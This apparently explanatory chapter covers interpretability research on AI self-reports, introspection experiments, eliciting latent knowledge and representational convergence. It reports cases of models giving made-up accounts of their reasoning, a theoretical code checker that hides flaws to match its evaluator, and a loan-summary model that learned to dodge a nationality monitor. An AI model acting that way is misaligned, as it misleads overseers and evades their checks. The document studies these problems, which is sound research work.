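Anthropic publicly announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paper more cautiously advises users to read the descriptions for general themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods.

In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work that could soon make models safer. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. Tools that translate activations into text had become the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team didn't yet consider them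 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A false description does less harm if someone checks it before acting on it. The researchers who read that Claude was thinking about Russian didn't have to rely on the verbalizer alone, because they could look at the training data.

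## Can an AI system be trained or asked to report its own beliefs?

When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95 for 36 + 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is how schools teach addition. The researchers traced what happened inside the model and found that it had used a different method.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

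Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other computes only the last digit, which must be 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found no step in which Claude carried a 1.

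The researchers also tested the last-digit path by intervening on it. Claude uses the same path to predict the year in some academic citations, where it has to add a journal's volume number to the year before the journal began. In one case, they replaced the component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the component supplies the last digit.

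This is good evidence that Claude uses the paths the researchers found, but weaker evidence that it doesn't carry. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Claude might carry in the part the method misses.

When Claude explains how it adds, it may be describing how people add rather than what it does itself. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to develop its own way of doing sums. People have a similar weakness. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that we often make up explanations of our own behaviour without realising it.

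### Inserting a concept

To test whether a model can ever report its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore put a known state into the model. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected a thought and what it was about.

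When Lindsey inserted a thought at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, reported it about 20% of the time. A report counted only if the model made it before mentioning the inserted concept, such as bread, because otherwise it might have inferred the thought from its own odd choice of words. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything.

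To test whether the inserted patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey inserted the same patterns and asked unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model didn't say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought just so it could talk about the inserted concept, such as bread. Told that it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still detected 18% of the insertions. Random patterns worked much less well. Even when they were much stronger, the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

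In another experiment, Lindsey filled in Claude's reply to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the pattern for bread into the activations before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant it, and it gave a reason why bread had come to mind. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, as a genuine report should, although the reason it gave was made up.

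### What do the models notice?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large models with public weights, Qwen and Llama, inserting 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen detected an insertion in 53.9% of the trials where it gave a usable answer, but it named the right concept no more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual without being able to identify what it was.

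Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether it felt as though it had hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At one setting, it said yes 29% and 16% of the time, respectively. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said yes to either question. At many layers, however, it was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought, so some of its apparent successes came from a tendency to say yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this tendency explained the whole effect in a much smaller Llama model.

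Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raised a different objection. In Lindsey's trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" were true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, the researchers sometimes left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had done well on a version of Lindsey's test often reported this prompt as an injected thought. Even when given "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart.

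Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave models a task they couldn't solve just by sensing that something was odd. They showed a model ten words, inserted a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which position they had changed. The text was the same every time. Random guessing among the positions would be correct 10% of the time, but the three models averaged 44%, 54% and 66%. When nothing had changed, they correctly reported no change in 63%, 89% and 88% of trials. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

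Singh and colleagues would count this as introspection in the strict sense only if the model also represents its own state *as* its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would be accurate without representing its state in this way. Zou and colleagues set a weaker standard, accepting a report that depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on the model's own output and isn't just a direct translation of the change into words. This may be enough for someone trying to verify a model's reports, since a thermometer doesn't need to understand temperature to be accurate. But the models meet the weaker standard only for simple, artificial changes, and reporting that something happened at the sixth word is much less than reporting what one believes.

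Training also affects what a model reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that one model, before its assistant training, claimed to detect an inserted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After the training, it gave no false alarms but missed most of the inserted thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes the model refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence too.

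A state can affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained detectable in its activations. When asked, the model reported the state at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched control trials. After training, however, it could name the state without error.

Such training can generalise. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights learned to name inserted concepts that it had not met in training. But *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) warns that a trained model may learn to rely on some other signal that usually accompanies the state it is supposed to report. The researchers in the 2025 study could mark every answer because they had inserted the concepts themselves. Trainers can't mark reports of a model's ordinary beliefs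 this way, because nobody inserted those beliefs.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its questioners can't observe. The obvious method is to reward answers that people judge to be correct. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), this might produce either a "direct translator", which reports what it represents internally, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from their limited evidence.

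*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that checks computer code. An engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the system earns a reward when it gives the same label. Suppose all the engineer's labels are right. After training, someone gives the system a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see.

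| Code | Engineer's label | Honest system that sees the flaws | System that predicts the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, no flaw | correct | correct | correct |
| In training, obvious flaw | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| After training, hidden flaw | correct | incorrect | correct |

Both systems get full marks in training. They give different answers about the last program, but the engineer would mark the honest system's answer wrong. Two different goals fit the same record of behaviour, as with the delivery robot's reward functions.

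Friedl and colleagues define honesty in terms of the system's own model of the world. If the question is about *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when, for every other possible answer *ŷ*,

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the system observes)

where the probabilities are the system's own. An honest answer can therefore be false. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes honestly make the wrong call. Developers usually can't read these probabilities, so they reward answers that seem true to them and hope that the system becomes honest as a result.

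The main theorem shows that this hope comes with no guarantee. It has four conditions:

1. The system's reward depends on whether its answer agrees with the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
3. The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
4. The training method is indifferent between systems that do as well as possible in training, which means that it might produce any of them, for all the developers know.

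If all four conditions hold, training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. A system that always tries to agree with the engineer does as well as possible in training, because the engineer is always right there. By the fourth condition, training may therefore produce this system. When it later meets a program that would fool the engineer, it will call the program correct, even if it has found the flaw.

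A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict these mistakes, every system that earns the most reward possible is dishonest. For example, an engineer may always approve code with a certain kind of flaw. A system that detects the flaw loses its reward by mentioning it, so the best policy is to approve the code too. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer presses the wrong key one time in ten, answering truthfully still earns a reward nine times out of ten, and no other policy does better.

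### Will training fail?

The main theorem implies that a system with a perfect record in training could still be dishonest. It doesn't imply that training is likely to produce such a system.

The theorem depends mainly on the fourth condition, that the training method is indifferent and might produce any system with a perfect record. Such a method might produce a dishonest system, because the proof shows that a dishonest system with a perfect record exists. But real training methods favour some solutions over others. Predicting the engineer may be harder than checking the code, since the system has to know about the engineer's blind spots as well as about programming. If developers could show that their method favours the honest system for a reason like this, the method wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. To show this, they would need evidence other than the system's marks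 in training.

The theorem concerns only training that depends solely on behaviour, so it also does not rule out methods that look inside the system. The two code checkers give the same answers in training, but a judgement about the code controls the answer in one and a prediction about the engineer controls it in the other. Researchers might find which of these controls the answer, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback in training.

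This would be difficult because a probe trained on the engineer's labels may learn to detect "the engineer would approve this" instead of "this is correct", since the two always go together in the training examples. Researchers could tell which it has learned by asking a second engineer to plant flaws that the first won't notice. A probe that still detects these flaws isn't just predicting the first engineer's approval. But nobody can plant a flaw that is too subtle for any engineer to understand, and people would most need the system's help with those flaws.

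*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of different quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and later asking it to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn that better evaluators come closer to the truth and continue that trend. But it might instead learn to imitate a slightly better engineer, and the available labels wouldn't show which it had learned. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that has to state its hidden assumptions in ordinary language and assign them consistent probabilities. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

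### When the system has no such concept

So far the engineer and the system have disagreed only about whether a program is correct. Friedl and colleagues assume that the engineer and the system share variables, so the system's model of the world includes everything the engineer can ask about. They also assume that each question clearly refers to one of these variables.

Without those assumptions, two thinkers may divide the world into different things, so a question in one's terms has no exact counterpart in the other's. This is called an ontology mismatch. Othello-GPT is an easy case. It represents discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, and we can translate a question about black discs into its terms once we know whose turn it is.

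Suppose instead that the engineer calls a program correct if it does what its written specification requires. The system has no such concept, and only estimates how often a program will cause trouble for its users. A program can break its specification harmlessly, or follow a bad specification and cause trouble every day. The system has no probability that a program is correct in the engineer's sense, so the definition of honesty doesn't apply when the engineer asks. It could say "correct" whenever it expects little trouble. Its answers would match the engineer's for most programs, but someone would have to decide whether this was a good enough translation.

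Ontology mismatch therefore means that even a system trying to answer honestly could mislead the engineer. A researcher who could read all the system's probabilities would not find the one the engineer asked about. If several translations fit equally well, there may be no fact about which is the system's real answer, as Quine thought about his linguist's translations. The impossibility theorem shows that honesty is hard to guarantee even when both sides have the same concepts.

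### Testing a lie detector

We can't simply trust a system's reports, so a detector that shows when the system is trying to deceive us would be useful. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test one. To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need cases in which they already know whether a model was deceiving someone. The paper is about strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. To label a case, researchers therefore have to know what the model believed and intended, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

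Behaviour can mislead people without being intended to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then run out and play. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues describe a similar case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been hiding its reasons, though Smith and colleagues think a learned habit is more likely.

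Researchers often get models to deceive by giving them a role, and it is unclear whether a model that plays a liar is lying. A prompt may also change what the model believes. If a model normally says a drug is safe but calls it dangerous after reading a forged report, it may have been honest both times.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these difficulties and think that each would help but that none is enough:

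- Researchers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intentions. They would still have to know what it believes.
- They could use the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Smith and colleagues thought that this worked for the models of 2025 but might not work for later ones.
- They could train a model to deceive. But a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex, with no aim of making Alice believe anything.
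- They could collect cases of deception that arise in ordinary use, where it is again hard to establish what the model believed and intended.
- They could build a detector from simple cases and hope that it works on complicated ones. To check, they would need a complicated case whose answer they knew.

They also recommend changing the situation slightly to see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog gives up when its owner looks sceptical, it may be keeping track of what the owner believes. Researchers could tell the loan model that nobody is monitoring its summaries. If it then mentions nationality openly, it was probably hiding something before. If it keeps writing critical summaries, habit is the better explanation. But the researchers would first have to find out whether the model believed them.

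## Do separate minds arrive at the same concepts?

Just as sharks and dolphins separately evolved similar shapes, thinkers who deal with the same world may end up with similar concepts. If they do, an interpreter's concepts may match another thinker's even though she can't inspect that thinker's mind and doesn't trust its reports.

### How convergence would answer the constructivist

Von Glasersfeld held that adaptation produces only fit, because keys of many shapes can open the same lock. But if one key has to open a thousand different locks, far fewer shapes will work. Similarly, many sets of concepts might be good enough for one simple task, but perhaps only a few are good enough for thousands of difficult ones. Two thinkers who succeed at all those tasks would then probably have similar concepts.

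This argument concludes that successful thinkers match each other, which is all an interpreter needs, and using it does not require comparing a concept with the world. It also addresses how many rival models would work equally well, a question that von Glasersfeld's own argument leaves out.

He could reply that nobody has shown the number is small. He could also say that people's concepts agree because they have similar bodies and goals, in which case a very different thinker might not share those concepts.

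### Natural abstractions

In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason why the number might be small. A rabbit contains an enormous number of atoms, but hardly any of the detail about them affects what happens across the field. A fox there only needs to know roughly where the rabbit is, how big it is and which way it is running. Wentworth's first claim is that most things are like this, so a short summary contains nearly everything about them that matters far away. He thinks human concepts are typically such summaries.

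Wentworth's second claim is that many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries. If he is right, Quine's linguist has a good reason to translate "gavagai" as "rabbit". Lewis also thought that some meanings are more natural than others, but Wentworth's hypothesis is about what learners will learn, so experiments can test it. Wentworth hoped to develop an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in any environment.

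A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. Scientists sometimes have competing theories of the same phenomenon, each with its own concepts. What counts as "far away" also depends on the thinker. A flea on the rabbit has little use for the fox's summary, but the warmth of the skin and the thickness of the fur matter a lot to it.

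### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as pictures and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. Pictures and text are like two sets of shadows cast by the same objects.

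"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many complicated alternatives.

They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world, where every event has exactly one picture and one description. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Its best strategy is to make the similarity between *a* and *b* equal, apart from a constant, to

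log [*P*(*a* and *b* together) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

If fire appears in 1% of scenes, smoke in 2%, and both in 1%, they occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance. The similarity is then log 50, or about 3.9. A network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would both learn this number, because the frequencies are the same in both.

Huh and colleagues worked out which colours tend to occur together in pictures, and separately took the similarities between colour words from models trained on text. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

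Words and images can't always convey the same things. Huh and colleagues admit that a description can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also note that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### Measuring whether two networks agree

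A network represents each picture or sentence as a list of numbers, called an embedding. We can compare two networks by looking at which items each one places close together. We can't compare their embeddings number by number, because the first number may represent different things in the two networks.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (10, 5) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (7, 5) |
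| Car | (6, 0) | (10, 1) |
| Lorry | (6, 2) | (9, 1) |

The coordinates are quite different, but in both networks the cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are the car and lorry. The relative distances also differ. The cat and dog are half as far apart as the car and lorry in network A, and three times as far apart in network B.

Huh and colleagues measured agreement by finding each item's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and calculating

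score = average of (number of neighbours in common ÷ *k*)

With *k* = 1, networks A and B score 1, the maximum. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researchers gave pictures from Wikipedia to the vision model and the pictures' captions to the language model. They then checked whether the neighbours of a picture corresponded to the neighbours of its caption.

More capable language models agreed more closely with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

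### Is the convergence real?

Scores like these can rise even when networks are not becoming more alike. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) give two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. On some measures, networks with longer embeddings look more similar just by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so networks with more layers are more likely to get a high score by chance.

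To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times to find the threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, then calculated

corrected score = (score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

with zero as the minimum. If the original score is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3, the corrected score is only about 0.14.

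Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure that compares the similarities between all the items at once. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

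Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even this. The earlier tests used only 1,024 pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours might not be very similar to it. With millions of items, a vision model might match a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the picture's caption with one about the same make of car.

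When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. Agreement stayed steady when they counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. So the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that, among recent language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer went with closer agreement with vision models, though the trend partly continued for tests of predicting text and common sense.

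*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found agreement beyond the nearest neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links. For networks A and B, these links are cat–dog, car–lorry and cat–car. All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would explain, and more capable models generally shared more.

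You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the networks. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the scores for neighbours and links fell to 35–39% of their original level. Stricter scoring was bound to lower the scores, but the tendency for more capable models to agree more also weakened. These tests used 1,024 items too, so the agreement they found may be equally coarse.

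Some of the similarity between networks may come from their design, not from what they learn. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 after training. CKA is one of the measures that can be inflated, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. Still, a high score clearly doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing.

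### Translating without a dictionary

The picture tests rely on researchers knowing which caption belongs to which picture. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate between two networks without any such pairs. They took a million embeddings from one text model and a million embeddings of different texts from another, then trained a translator to meet three main requirements. Translated embeddings had to look like the second model's own, translating them back had to recover the originals, and any two embeddings had to be as similar after translation as before.

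The researchers tested the translator on embeddings of new texts. For each text, they checked whether the translated embedding was closer to the second model's embedding of the same text than to its embeddings of about 8,000 others. This was true for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of text models, including pairs for which the untranslated embeddings did no better than guessing.

This is the best evidence that two networks can share enough structure for someone to match their contents from the structure alone. But all the models learned from human text. Training the translator was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Accuracy was lower for CLIP, a model trained on pictures as well as text, ranging from almost zero to 72%. On medical records, which differed from the texts used to train the translator, accuracy between text models ranged from 1%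 to 100%.

### One network, several dictionaries

Even if two networks share an overall structure, there may be more than one way to divide that structure into concepts. Researchers often look for a network's concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of "features" (patterns of activation) and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. A feature might respond to percentages, or to words like "often" and "sometimes".

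Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations of the same network, changing only the random starting numbers. The two dictionaries shared only 30% of their features for the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a much smaller model. Even after nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the others, and some of these were easy to interpret. They concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

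This sounds like von Glasersfeld's view, but later work makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the older model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, these unstable features covered much the same range of activations in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field without sharing a direction, if one uses north and east and the other uses north-east and north-west.

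The stability of features across runs also depends on settings such as how many features each description can use. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64 features per description, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256.

These results show that two observers can find different concepts in the same activations, so a researcher should check a feature against several dictionaries before treating it as the model's own. Because the dictionaries all describe one network, their differences aren't evidence that two networks have different concepts.

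### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that differ inside. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it for every point draws a picture that shows all of its behaviour. The first network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where people "bred" pictures by choosing the ones they liked from each generation. Kumar and colleagues trained the second in the usual way to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

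In the Picbreeder network, the two sides of the skull share most of their processing from an early stage, and different neurons handle features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. The second network builds the same picture from disorderly patterns that aren't symmetrical until the last layer, and changing one weight usually just distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this representation "fractured" because it splits what could be a single idea into several disconnected pieces. They considered whether the second network would seem more orderly if they changed combinations of weights instead of single ones. But changing many weights together in random directions also distorted its skull, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways.

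They suspect that language models have the same problem. The early model GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but said that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. It made the same mistake in all three attempts, which suggests that it didn't use one general method for adding objects.

However, drawing one skull is a narrow task, and Huh and colleagues expect convergence only in networks that are good at many tasks. If the second network also had to draw the skull winking or opening its mouth, the patchwork might no longer be good enough.

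### Do models sort things as people do?

To compare models with people, psychologists often show someone three things and ask which is the odd one out. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a collection of 4.7 million such judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. Researchers can find a model's choice by working out which two of the three objects have the most similar embeddings and picking the third, or they can ask the model directly. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used 35,000 similarity judgements from each of 77 language models.

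Researchers asked GPT-4 how similar various colours and consonants were, then arranged them so that similar ones were close together. The arrangements resembled those based on people's judgements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that GPT-4 had no direct experience of colour or sound. But people have written a great deal about both, so it may have learned these patterns from that writing.

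The resemblance is weaker for figurative language. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models agreed fairly well with people on a surface-level comparison, but less well on the whole pattern of similarities between sentences. On this second comparison, people agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them, and one Llama model's correlation with people was 0.32 for idioms and almost zero for sarcasm.

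These comparisons need a human standard, but people also differ in how they think about a finch or a seal. A map of distances between concepts also can't capture everything about people's judgements. The psychologist Amos Tversky found that people thought North Korea was more similar to China than China was to North Korea, but a distance is the same in both directions.

### Would the same geometry mean the same concepts?

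Two thinkers' concepts could have exactly the same pattern of similarities and still differ in which concept occupies which place. For example, someone's idea of north might be our idea of east, her idea of east our idea of south, and so on round the compass. She would agree with us about which directions are opposite and which are at right angles, so we could discover the difference by asking her to point north, but not by asking her how similar the directions are.

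This is possible because the compass is symmetrical. Less regular structures allow fewer rearrangements. In the example with four items, eight ways of assigning the labels keep the same nearest neighbours, including one that swaps the animals with the vehicles. But only the original labels preserve all the distances in network A. Real networks match more closely in their neighbours than in their distances, but neighbours do less to determine the labels. With thousands of items, the pattern of neighbours may be irregular enough to determine them anyway. The success of Jha and colleagues' translator suggests that text models' embeddings are usually irregular enough.

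Even when only one way of matching the labels works, two thinkers may not have the same concepts. If we replace every rabbit on someone's mental map with a rabbit stage, and do the same for every other animal, the distances on it needn't change. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that the Platonic representation hypothesis lacks a criterion for what a representation is about. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations in particular tasks.

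Models whose representations have similar geometry can still use them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that language models' representations agreed mainly while the models were processing the question, before they decided on an answer. The agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, and did not extend to how they reached their decisions.

People can also agree about similarity but reason differently. A biologist and a pupil who thinks whales are fish may both say that a whale is more like a shark than like a horse, because they are thinking of its shape and where it lives. But they will disagree about whether whales have gills.
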